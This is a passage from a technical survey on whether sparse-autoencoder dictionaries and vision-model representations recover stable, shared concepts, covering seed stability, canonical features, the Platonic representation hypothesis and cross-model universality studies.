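If an autoencoder divides a smooth property such as tilt at arbitrary points, a second training run need not divide it at the same points. Training twice on the same embeddings is therefore an easy way to check how far the data determine the concepts.

The usual test pairs the atoms of two runs that differ only in their random seed and averages the pairs' cosine similarity. If $\pi$ is a way of pairing the $c$ atoms $d_i$ of one dictionary with those of the other, the score is

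$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

The pairing has to be one to one. If one run produced five near-copies of a "sand" atom and the other produced one, a nearest-neighbour score would count five matches, while one-to-one pairing counts only one.

An average similarity of 0.5 could mean that half the atoms returned or that every atom shifted by 60 degrees. Even if every atom shifted, the two dictionaries could still describe the same plane. For example, one run might represent a plane with three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which would give every matched pair a similarity of 0.5.

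The score expected by chance also varies with the number of dimensions. Two sets of 2,000 random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions would score only about 0.1, but random directions can match quite well in a space with few dimensions.

### A low score on DINOv2 and a proposed remedy

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues compared several ways of learning 2,000 atoms from DINOv2 embeddings. They trained each method four times:

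| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder with a penalty on the weights | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The two methods based on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older form of dictionary learning, gave nearly the same atoms on each run but reconstructed the embeddings poorly. With an ordinary autoencoder, the second most important concept for recognising rabbits in one run had no real counterpart in another, where the atom matched to it had a similarity of 0.58.

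Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy based on archetypal analysis, a technique that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994. An ordinary autoencoder can point an atom in any direction, including directions in which no real embedding lies. An archetypal autoencoder makes each atom a weighted average of real embeddings, with positive weights that sum to 1. DINOv2 produces hundreds of millions of patch embeddings from ImageNet, so the researchers first used k-means to reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is then

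$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $C$ is a centre, each row of $W$ holds the weights for one atom, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction of limited size. The correction lets atoms move slightly outside the region that the centres span, and this relaxed version rebuilt the embeddings almost as accurately as TopK.

The relaxed archetypal version also did better than TopK on a test where the right answer was known. The researchers made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, such as different gems, and checked whether each object had an atom that signalled its presence. With DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal version was right 94.5% of the time and TopK 81.4%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time for a set of nine and 80% for a set of twenty, so the difference is more impressive than it looks.

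### What the shared starting point explains

A simpler explanation for the high stability score is that all the archetypal runs started from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every run placed its initial atoms at the same k-means centres, so the distance between any two dictionaries was zero before training began. The encoder weights and the order of the data did differ between runs. The ordinary TopK runs started from unrelated random dictionaries.

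Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilization, which is the movement of runs with different starting points towards the same dictionary. A method that started every run from the same dictionary and never changed it would be perfectly stable, but that would not be evidence that the data favour those atoms.

To test this on DINOv2, they used the public demonstration that Fel and colleagues had released, which contains only pictures of rabbits. They gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same k-means starting point as the archetypal one. These are their results, with distances converted to similarities:

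| Method on DINOv2 rabbit images | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.567 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.757 | 54.2% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.932 | 57.0% |

The shared starting point was enough to produce high agreement between runs, and the archetypal constraint reduced that agreement. When Brzozowski and Chung switched off the constraint in the archetypal autoencoder, they got exactly the TopK result. The two programs are mathematically the same without the constraint, so this match isn't independent confirmation.

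The DINOv2 experiment does not include archetypal runs with different starting points, so it can't show whether the constraint would make separate runs on images return more similar concepts. It also covers only one class of image and one group of settings.

Brzozowski and Chung did test different starting points on text, using a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. They tracked the average distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. Over 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), this distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 for archetypal runs with random starts. For ordinary TopK runs it fell to 0.17. Both methods stabilized, but the archetypal constraint slowed them down. A second text experiment repeated the comparison with shared starts and gave the same ranking as the rabbit images. Stability was 0.800 for TopK with random starts, 0.830 for the archetypal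 version and 0.888 for TopK with a shared start.

Their other criticism concerns data that aren't centred on zero. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so if all the embeddings lie off to one side, atoms near them look similar whatever they represent. Suppose two atoms share an offset of length 0.65 and otherwise differ by perpendicular vectors of length 1. Their similarity is

$$\frac{0.65^2}{0.65^2 + 1} \approx 0.30,$$

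although the parts that distinguish them have nothing in common. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average similarity of 0.298 between k-means centres for DINOv2, which fell to about zero when they subtracted the mean. For Pythia it fell from 0.362 to 0.002.

The archetypal paper reports standardising the data, which would have removed the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public demonstration or the accompanying software library, though the published experiments may still have included it. In any case, an offset that gives unrelated centres a similarity of 0.3 is much too small to explain a stability of 0.927, so the shared start matters more.

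One could defend a fixed start as part of the method, like the fixed rule in principal component analysis, since people who share a dictionary benefit from getting the same one each time. But testing whether k-means finds the same centres would still require rerunning it with new seeds and new images.

The collage results are stronger evidence because they compare atoms with known objects rather than with another run. Good starting points might still account for part of the improvement. Repeating the collage test on an ordinary TopK autoencoder given the same centres would show whether they do.

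### Which atoms survive a change of seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 atoms, on the language model Pythia-160M. The runs used the same text in the same order but different random starts. The similarities of the matched pairs had two peaks, one for close matches and one for pairs with little in common, so a middling average can come from a mix of both.

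An atom counted as shared if it had the same partner whether the matching used the atoms themselves or the encoder directions that detect them, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of atoms met this standard. The share was 30% for an autoencoder with about 131,000 atoms trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

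Many of the unmatched atoms were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something else. A DINOv2 atom that clearly responds to rippled light could likewise be missing from the next run.

Atoms that were active more often were more likely to recur in all nine runs. Overlap between runs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more atoms active at once. The last finding may help explain the low score for TopK on DINOv2, where Fel and colleagues allowed about a tenth of the 2,000 atoms to be active at once.

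Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs, because otherwise they would have to interpret the dictionary again after each retraining. They report an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a language model, ignoring the direction's sign. This could be compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result. If 60% of atoms matched at 0.98 and the other 40% at 0.5, the average would be 0.79, even though the second group had no close counterparts.

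Song and colleagues also built artificial data from 16 known atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When the autoencoders were set to learn 16 atoms, TopK recovered the true atoms with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. Random directions would score roughly 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the standard autoencoder had recovered almost nothing. TopK had an advantage because it was set to use the true number of active atoms, which nobody knows for photographs.

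The two groups disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the weights agreed more across runs than TopK autoencoders, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. The DINOv2 scores in *Archetypal SAE* are consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose suggested that different numbers of unused atoms may partly explain the conflict.

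Atoms that have no match in another run can still reflect reproducible structure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares seeds across several models, layers and types of autoencoder. The stable atoms carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and removing a single unstable atom has little effect. But the unstable atoms as a group tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur between runs, like the three atoms that divide a plane differently each time. The unstable atoms in this study mostly responded to rare surface features of text. The proportions could be quite different for images, where every dictionary has some continuous properties to divide, such as tilt and position.

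### What a canonical set of concepts would require

Even if two dictionaries of the same size agree perfectly, their agreement might depend on that size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on language models.

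To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 atoms. They then added atoms from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If an added atom reduces the reconstruction error, it contains information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the atom probably duplicates existing ones, so the reconstruction includes the same information twice. In that case, they replaced the existing atoms with the new one.

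Atoms whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the error. The 1,536-atom dictionary contained 657 of them. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the 768-atom dictionary had no similar atom. When this atom was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.589, about twice as much as the larger one's. The smaller dictionary therefore lacked some information altogether.

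This is limited evidence against a concept basis, because a large enough dictionary might still be complete even though a small one can't be. But larger dictionaries have another problem, which researchers call feature splitting, in which several narrower atoms tend to replace a broad one. In earlier work on language models, a larger dictionary replaced a single atom for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, with separate atoms for letters, digits and encoded text.

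Large dictionaries can also combine concepts. Suppose images contain circles, squares and triangles, each coloured red, green or blue. Six atoms are enough to describe them, one for each colour and one for each type of shape, with two active for each shape in an image. A dictionary with nine atoms can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own atom, so only one is active. A limit on activity favours the nine combinations even though they add no information, for much the same reason that it favours a separate atom for labradors.

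Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. It described 49,152 GPT-2 atoms using 2,304 simpler ones, with about four active for each. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that begin with a capital E and a few other things. A language model that read the descriptions of an atom's parts picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The simpler atoms also resembled those in dictionaries of similar size trained directly on GPT-2.

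However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The parts of Einstein's atom therefore describe it only roughly, and they could leave out whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment makes it unlikely that the atoms are indivisible, but it doesn't establish that their parts are indivisible either. Leask and colleagues accept this and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

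### The case for atoms that larger dictionaries keep

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that canonical units may exist after all and that small dictionaries contain only the most common ones. Their theory assumes that every embedding is an exact weighted sum of at most $K$ atoms from a dictionary of $M$. The atoms must be distinct enough that the embedding determines which ones are active, and every combination of $K$ atoms must occur with sufficiently varied weights.

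Under these assumptions, they prove that no other exact dictionary can do equally well in the following sense:

- No dictionary of any size can describe every embedding with fewer than $K$ active atoms.
- A dictionary of $M$ atoms with at most $K$ active must be the original one, apart from the order of its atoms.
- A dictionary with fewer than $M$ atoms must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them.

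For example, if the true dictionary had 10,000 atoms with at most 30 active, a dictionary of 9,999 atoms would need at least 60 active for some embeddings. Earlier uniqueness results, which rely on the spark condition, only compared dictionaries with the same size and number of active atoms. The new theorem doesn't show that such atoms exist. It also requires that every combination can occur, which is as doubtful for photographs as before.

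A second theorem deals with dictionaries that are too small to represent the embeddings exactly. Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and has room for only a few words. Inventing the word "sidewalktree" would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then require "sidewalktree" and another word to remove the sidewalk. If trees and sidewalks often appear separately, the ordinary words are the better choice, and they stay useful as the vocabulary grows.

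More precisely, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms ordered from most to least common. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ must contain a close match for atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant and the sum covers all the atoms that the dictionary has no room for. Common atoms therefore appear first, and larger dictionaries keep them while adding rarer ones. The theorem assumes that the dictionary allows the right number of active atoms.

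Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained autoencoders on 90 million texts, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 atoms. An atom counted as persistent if it had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of atoms persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. When the researchers matched atoms by the texts that activated them instead of by their directions, 59.7% and 66.4% persisted.

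They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on different collections of text. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. At most 15% of principal components were shared, and usually about 1%, so similarity between the collections can't easily explain the overlap. As the theory predicts, common atoms were more likely to persist and to be shared.

The agreement is much better than the theorem guarantees. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the theorem guarantees only about $\sqrt{m/C}$ atoms. For a dictionary of 4,096, that is 64 atoms when $C$ is 1 and fewer when $C$ is larger. The experiment found agreement on almost 3,000. The theory predicted that common atoms would persist, but not how many. These atoms make up little more than 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result doesn't show whether the rest would reappear in a rerun.

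The theory predicts that with feature splitting, a general atom can disappear as a dictionary grows and return when it grows further. With one atom for pets, a dictionary represents pets in general. With two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat". With three, it can represent pets, dogs and cats separately. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words that begin with "a". A small dictionary had an atom for all of them, a medium one had separate atoms for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and so on, and the largest had both kinds.

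The temporary loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries more active atoms. The number of active atoms may explain why their conclusions differ from those of Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries had about 35 to 44 at every size, while Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in their largest dictionaries. Too tight a limit could have forced the GPT-2 autoencoders to combine concepts. If so, the "Einstein" atom is a result of the wrong settings and isn't evidence that canonical units don't exist. Retraining the large GPT-2 dictionaries with more active atoms would test this.

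There is very little evidence for images. Gemini Embedding 2 accepts images as well as text, and Peng and colleagues mention that some colour features respond to the same colours in both. But their main experiments used text, and they varied the dictionary size and the data, not the random seed. An image version of these experiments would train dictionaries of many sizes on DINOv2 patches, with one series using ImageNet and another using street scenes. If the theory is right, atoms for things common to both datasets, such as sky, should persist across sizes and recur in both series, while atoms for dog breeds should appear only in the ImageNet series.

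Such a test could wrongly count atoms as persistent when they only divide up a continuous property. Suppose a small dictionary divides the circle of tilts with eight evenly spaced atoms, and a larger one uses sixteen, also evenly spaced but starting from an unrelated angle. Every old atom then lies within 11.25 degrees of a new one, a similarity of at least 0.98. All eight would count as persistent even though no tilt is special. Researchers would therefore have to check whether atoms keep exactly the same positions or merely have close neighbours because the larger dictionary's atoms are closer together.

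### Changing the autoencoder to improve agreement

Another approach is to change the autoencoder so that the data constrain more tightly which atoms it learns. Nelson and colleagues made three changes to TopK. The first allows negative weights, so that one atom can represent both "brighter" and "darker". The second adds a penalty when atoms that are likely to be active together overlap too much, since their approximate uniqueness theorem requires atoms that occur together to be distinct. The third is the five-step encoder.

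They also measured agreement in a new way. After pairing the atoms of two runs, they compared which ones were active for the same patch. The score is the number of active atoms that match divided by the number active in at least one run. These were the results on DINOv2, for dictionaries of 4,096 atoms with 40 active:

| Autoencoder | Similarity of atoms | Overlap of active atoms | Reconstruction error |
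|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| With negative weights | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| With negative weights and overlap penalty | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| With all three changes | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

An overlap of 0.519 means that about 27 of the 40 active atoms match, and 0.585 means that about 30 do. The penalty therefore improves agreement modestly but slightly increases error. Adding the five-step encoder gives the most accurate reconstruction but the worst agreement, with about 21 matches.

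The same changes worked almost perfectly on artificial data. When the true atoms pointed in random directions, all three changes together raised the similarity between runs from 0.606 for TopK to 0.999. Real embeddings must differ from these data in some important way. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, but say the dictionaries may also be too small. On Pythia, allowing negative weights improved agreement most, raising the overlap of active atoms from 0.398 to 0.631, and the other two changes reduced it again.

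After their paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues found a mistake in their theorem while checking it with the proof software Lean. Their original assumption about how much the weights vary was too weak. The corrected version requires the weights within each observed combination to spread over a region of nonzero volume, and the conclusion still holds. They think realistic data will usually meet this requirement, but they haven't proved it.

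Nelson and colleagues' result for ordinary TopK may be the most surprising. Its atoms had an average similarity of 0.836, compared with 0.542 in *Archetypal SAE* and 0.567 in Brzozowski and Chung's experiment. All three tests used DINOv2, but the dictionary sizes, numbers of active atoms, images and training procedures differed. Nelson and colleagues also ignored the sign of the similarity and trained every autoencoder with the same carefully chosen procedure, which they say strongly affects stability. The claim that only half of DINOv2's concepts survive a rerun therefore applies to particular autoencoders, not to DINOv2 in general.

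### How to run a fair stability test

A fair test has to separate the influence of the data from that of the starting point, and it should show which atoms agree. For an image encoder, it could go as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from the embeddings, and keep the encoder, images, dictionary size and number of active atoms the same across runs.
2. Train at least five autoencoders with independent random starts. If the method begins with k-means, rerun that with a new seed each time. Train another group with a shared start and a different order of images, to measure how much agreement the start provides.
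3. Record the distance between dictionaries throughout training. If it starts high and falls, the runs are stabilizing.
4. Pair the atoms one to one and report the full distribution of similarities, with the share above 0.7 and 0.9 as well as the average. Compare it with the score for the untrained dictionaries and for randomly chosen embeddings.
5. Compare which atoms are active on new images. Two runs could have the same "sand" atom but use it for different patches.
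6. Check whether groups of unmatched atoms span the same plane or subspace in every run. If they do, treat the subspace as the candidate concept.
7. Repeat the test with dictionaries half and twice the size, more and fewer active atoms, and a different collection of images.

Reconstruction error has to appear beside every agreement score, because a method can score high on agreement while learning very little. Reporting common and rare atoms separately also helps. If the sky atom returns in all five runs and an atom for one breed of dog returns in two, an average over both hides the difference. Retraining with more photographs of that breed would show whether its atom was unstable because it was rare. If the atom still appears in only some runs despite plenty of examples, the encoder's representation probably allows several equally good ways to divide up dogs.

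## Whether different models and brains arrive at the same concepts

An atom that appears in every training run on DINOv2 could still be specific to DINOv2. That is less likely if the atom also appears in encoders with different designs and training images, or in animal brains, because these systems have little in common except the visual world.

This agreement is stronger evidence when the models and brains are more independent of each other. Suppose a concept that reflects the world has a 90% chance of appearing in any given encoder, while one that is an accident of training has a 30% chance. Each independent encoder that contains the concept then triples the odds that it reflects the world, so five of them multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$. But if all five learned from the same photographs, and the photographs determine whether the concept appears, they provide little more evidence than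 one encoder would.

### Two hypotheses that predict agreement

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. Under this hypothesis, only a small summary of a system's details matters far away from it, such as the slope of sand rather than its individual grains. Wentworth also proposed that these summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and that a wide range of minds and learning systems will arrive at them too.

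Wentworth and David Lorell later gave conditions under which two observers must agree. Suppose two observers each summarize two patches of the same beach. Once you know the first observer's summary, $M$, examining one patch doesn't help you predict the other. The second observer's summary, $R$, can be calculated from either patch alone, as the coarseness of the sand can. Given $M$, anything calculated from the first patch is independent of anything calculated from the second. Since $R$ can be calculated from either patch, it must be independent of itself given $M$, which is possible only if $M$ determines $R$. If both summaries meet both conditions, each observer can work out the other's summary from their own.

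The argument applies to any kind of observer, but a summary that meets both conditions may not exist. For example, a footprint that lies across the two patches links them, so $M$ has to describe it, but each patch alone may show too little of the footprint to recover that description.

The result also covers only which information the observers share, not how they divide it into concepts. As with brightness and warmth earlier, the concepts in a summary can be replaced by mixtures of them that carry the same information and pass the same tests. Two observers could therefore agree in Wentworth's sense without sharing any concepts. In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that the theorems available by then did not prove the hypothesis's main claims, and that little experimental evidence supported it.

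Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that the internal representations of neural networks converge on one ideal space as the networks become larger and more capable. According to the hypothesis, this space reflects the statistical structure of the world, and images, text and brain activity are all projections of the same reality.

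The main evidence is that larger networks' representations resemble each other more, but the measures of resemblance have a bias. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise the scores by itself. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares two networks' complete tables of similarities between images. If two networks give each of $n$ images $d$ random numbers that have nothing to do with each other, the ordinary version of CKA comes to about

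$$\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

For 1,000 images, the similarity score expected by chance is 0.09 with 100 numbers per image and 0.80 with 4,000. Deeper networks are also more likely to produce a high score by chance, because researchers often report the best match between any two layers and deeper networks have more pairs to compare.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the images in one network's list, so that they no longer matched the images in the other's, and recalculating the score many times. Real agreement has to exceed the scores from the shuffled lists. After this correction, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on which images are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those images are. Neighbour agreement is measured by overlap. For example, if six of the ten photographs closest to a beach scene in one network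 are also among the ten closest in another, the overlap is 0.6. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

It is still unclear what happens at larger scales. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that, given this result, the contrast between strong local agreement and weak global similarity can be interpreted in more than one way, because a network can preserve relations such as "closer to this image than to that one" while changing the distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the criteria for agreement in a single ordered structure. The convergence that the Platonic hypothesis claims is at the top, but the evidence for it, neighbour overlap, is near the bottom. Global similarity could also fail to grow because the networks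 are equally similar at every size, so the lack of growth doesn't show that they disagree.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the evidence fits the much weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, whether or not these capture reality. It draws on the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a unit is active for horses and also for cows at dusk, it could represent "horse", in which case its response to the cows is an error, or "horse or cow at dusk", in which case every response is correct. Finding the same unit in a second network doesn't help us choose between these readings.

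### The same geometry can hide different concepts

Even complete agreement on geometry would not give researchers a concept basis. Let one encoder's embeddings of two images be $x$ and $y$, and let a second encoder produce the same embeddings after a rotation $Q$. Then

$$(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x\cdot y,$$

so every distance, every angle and every list of nearest neighbours is identical. CKA gives the two encoders a perfect score of 1. But the second encoder's axes may again stand for mixtures of the first encoder's concepts.

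Rotating the encoders' representations to align them before comparison would show that they contain the same information, but not which axes are the concepts. To show that encoders share individual concepts, one must identify concepts in each separately and then check whether they match.

### What 162 vision models share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Florian Mahner, Johannes Roth and colleagues compared 162 networks, including 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 with other designs. Some learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone. Every network processed the same 22,248 photographs from the THINGS collection, 12 for each of its 1,854 kinds of object.

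For each network, they took the embeddings $x_i$ from the layer just before the output and calculated how similar each pair of photographs was:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then looked for a table $W$ with 50 columns and no negative entries such that

$$S \approx WW^\top.$$

Each column is one dimension, and its entries, called loadings, measure how strongly each photograph shows that dimension. Every network's loadings are for the same photographs, so the researchers could compare dimensions across networks without first aligning the embedding spaces.

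For any rotation $Q$, $WQ$ reproduces the similarities exactly as well as $W$. The ban on negative entries rules out most rotations if some photographs show only one dimension. Turning the loadings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ by 45 degrees, for example, makes one of the entries negative. But if the photographs closest to showing a single dimension had loadings of $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, one could turn the axes by about 26 degrees either way without making any entry negative. The dimensions therefore depend partly on the method as well as on the networks.

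To measure universality, Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of one network with the 50 of another, one to one, and calculated the squared cosine similarity $s$ of each pair. Two lists without negative numbers always overlap somewhat, so they also shuffled the photographs 1,000 times and recorded the value $a$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

$$\frac{s-a}{1-a},$$

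with anything below zero counted as zero. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.15 becomes 0.29, for example. A dimension's universality is the average of its corrected scores across the other 161 networks.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, with an average of about 0.2. When the researchers repeated the factorisation of a single network from different starting points, its dimensions matched with a median score of 0.84, which they use as a ceiling. The best dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the researchers did not retrain the networks for the repeats. A score of 0.54 could mean that the dimension has a moderately good match in every network, or that it has a nearly perfect match in about half of them and none in the rest.

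The researchers then grouped the dimensions into 1,059 clusters and chose one dimension from each. For each chosen dimension, they showed participants the 64 photographs with the highest loadings, with no more than one photograph per kind of object. The 432 participants who passed an attention check judged whether the photographs shared an object or idea, a visual property, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved an object or idea. A dimension for prepared food had a universality of 0.30, one for round, dial-like objects 0.15, and one that mixed animals, tools and landscapes 0.01.

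These judgements are noisy. When the researchers split the raters of a dimension into two groups, the groups typically chose the same majority label just over half the time. But a check without raters gave the same pattern. The better word embeddings of the objects' names predicted a dimension, the more universal it tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.62). The same was true of the objects' positions in WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of English (0.68). Universality was unrelated to how well simple image statistics, such as colour and contrast, predicted the dimension.

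The match with WordNet is partly circular as evidence that human concepts are natural. At least 64 of the 162 networks learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, which ImageNet's creators took from WordNet. Repeating the analysis with only self-supervised networks, including the measurement of universality, would show how much of the match depends on labels.

The dimensions specific to one network matter as much to its geometry as the shared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the similarities. The loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01 across all dimensions, and a median of 0.08 within networks). This could mean that the networks' idiosyncrasies are large, or that the method breaks up shared structure differently in each network. For example, the method can't recover concepts stored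 in superposition, because it allows only 50 additive dimensions.

### Whether the photographs decided the answer

THINGS was built to represent a broad range of objects that people can name. It has 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object, so differences between kinds are bound to account for much of the variation. A method that extracts the main patterns of similarity will produce dimensions such as "animal" and "food", and networks that can distinguish objects will tend to share them. If all 22,248 photographs had shown one beach at different hours, the shared dimensions would more likely have been the tide and the angle of the sun.

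Mahner and colleagues measured how much of each dimension's variance lies between kinds of object. The share was about 78% for the most universal tenth of dimensions and about 29% for the least universal tenth. We would expect this if networks share human-like object concepts, but also if the collection contains little else that they could represent in common.

As a check, the researchers recalculated universality using ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. The networks with the most universal dimensions on THINGS mostly also had the most universal dimensions on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The result therefore doesn't depend on neat, centred photographs. But the check compares only each network's average score, so it doesn't show that the same dimensions recurred or that the shared ones were again easy to name. Like THINGS, ObjectNet is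 a collection of nameable objects, and it can't show what networks would share on images of sand, bark, cracked paint or clouds.

When the networks compared objects of a single kind, their agreement was near chance. Given 12 photographs of cups, they agreed on how the cups differ no more than they did after the researchers had shuffled the photographs. Mahner and colleagues think 12 photographs are too few for this test, which is plausible. Until someone repeats it with hundreds, the study is evidence only that networks agree on the differences between kinds of object, such as cups and dogs.

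In their earlier layers, the networks may also share concepts that are hard to name. Average universality was 0.377 a tenth of the way through the networks and 0.196 at the layer before the output. Raters labelled only 3% of the early dimensions as purely about an object or idea, and 14% as a mixture of idea and appearance. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because each score is relative to the other networks at the same depth. Still, the networks seem to share simple visual patterns at least as much as they share concepts of objects, which fits with the edges that Olshausen and Field found without labels.

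A fairer test would use images that nobody chose for their objects, such as random frames from a camera on a moving animal, close-ups of surfaces, or microscope images. It would also use patch embeddings, because one embedding of a whole image can't show whether networks divide it into the same regions. If the shared dimensions were still the ones people can name, the link between universality and human concepts would be much more convincing.

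### Monkeys and people

Shared training photographs can't as easily explain why a network would agree with an animal's brain. Mahner and colleagues used recordings from two macaques that had looked at the same 22,248 photographs. Electrodes in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects, provided 298 recording sites reliable enough to use. For each site, the researchers predicted activity from a network's 50 dimensions and tested the predictions on held-out photographs.

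Networks with more universal dimensions predicted the monkeys' brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. Within networks, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted it better than the other half. The result was nearly the same after the researchers adjusted for how closely each network's dimensions followed the object categories, so the categories alone don't explain it.

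The comparison with people used about 4.6 million judgements in which a participant saw three objects and chose the odd one out. The correlation between universality and these human choices was 0.76, falling to 0.58 after the adjustment for object categories. The more universal halves of the dimensions predicted the participants' choices 42% of the time and the less universal halves 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference between the halves is real but small.

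A network whose dimensions are mostly noise will match neither other networks nor a brain, so part of these correlations may reflect only how good each decomposition is. The monkeys also provide only partly independent evidence. They didn't learn to see from photographs on the web, but their eyes and visual cortex are very similar to ours, and the experiment showed them photographs that people had taken of objects that people name. The result is stronger evidence for concepts that primates share than for concepts that any observer would reach.

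*Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes a more direct way to test the Platonic hypothesis. If greater size and competence push models towards a representation that brains also have, larger and more competent models should resemble brains more. The study tests language models, but one could test vision models the same way. The first part of the prediction, that size and competence push models towards a shared representation, seems to fail on the 162-network data, because universality had no reliable correlation with a network's size (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet ($-0.04$).

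### Dictionaries that several models share

Some researchers train a single dictionary on several models at once, rather than extracting concepts from each model and matching them later. In a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), which Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share the same units. At each training step, the program picks one model at random, turns its embedding of an image into a sparse code, and trains every decoder to reconstruct its own model's embedding of the image from that code.

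*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces every model to use the same units for the same image. Suppose DINO gives two units scores of 9 and 1, while CLIP gives them 0.5 and 4. If only one unit can be active, DINO's scores alone would activate the first and CLIP's the second. SPARC adds the scores, which gives 9.5 and 5, and activates the first unit in both models. Each model keeps its own score for that unit, so CLIP's stays at 0.5.

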